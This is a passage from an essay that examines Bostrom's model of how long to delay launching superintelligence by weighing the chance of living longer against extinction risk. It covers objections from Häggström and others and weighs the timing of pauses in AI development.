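The same problem affects Bostrom's results for the whole population. They assume a death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 205 million deaths, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. At that lower rate, if the risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of it a year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months, or somewhat less because people now alive will die faster as they age. His advice to launch at once still holds if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year. The case for haste therefore depends on slow safety research, and people who think the research is going well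 have more reason to wait than his tables suggest.

Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time left. He adds that people care about each other. If the 80-year-old man cares as much about each of two 30-year-old grandsons as about himself, he should accept the year's delay, because the grandsons together gain about 3.7 percentage points and he loses 2.6.

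A person deciding for humanity has a further reason for caution, because extinction also ends everything that would have come later. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that actors who value only their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. That is worrying if the people who decide when to launch AGI are elderly or ill.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

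In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the model for counting only the wellbeing of people alive today. He thinks that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's readers on LessWrong made similar complaints. People want their children to flourish and the world to continue, and a calculation of life-years leaves most of that out.

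Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. That defence is good enough for questions about a person's own survival, but the model has troubling results as a guide to policy. Bostrom notes that the chance of doom could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The simple version of the model would then approve of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

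Some of Bostrom's critics raised fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The risk of such fates would make haste less attractive even to a selfish old person, but the model doesn't include it. Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait.

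He also doubts that real pauses would resemble the one in his formula. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into secret military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when it ends. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds reasons for and against pausing late. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and late findings have less time to go out of date. But a late pause does not reduce the risks taken before it starts. It also depends on companies stopping when they are closest to AGI, and their pauses so far have lasted weeks.

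Looking after one's own health makes it easier to support a slowdown in AI development, because a healthier person is more likely to survive the wait. If superhuman AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of delay cuts that risk by a tenth, then waiting a year improves the odds of survival for anyone whose chance of dying that year is below about 2.4%. Americans reach that death rate in their early seventies. Someone who cuts their death rate by a fifth reaches it two or three years later.
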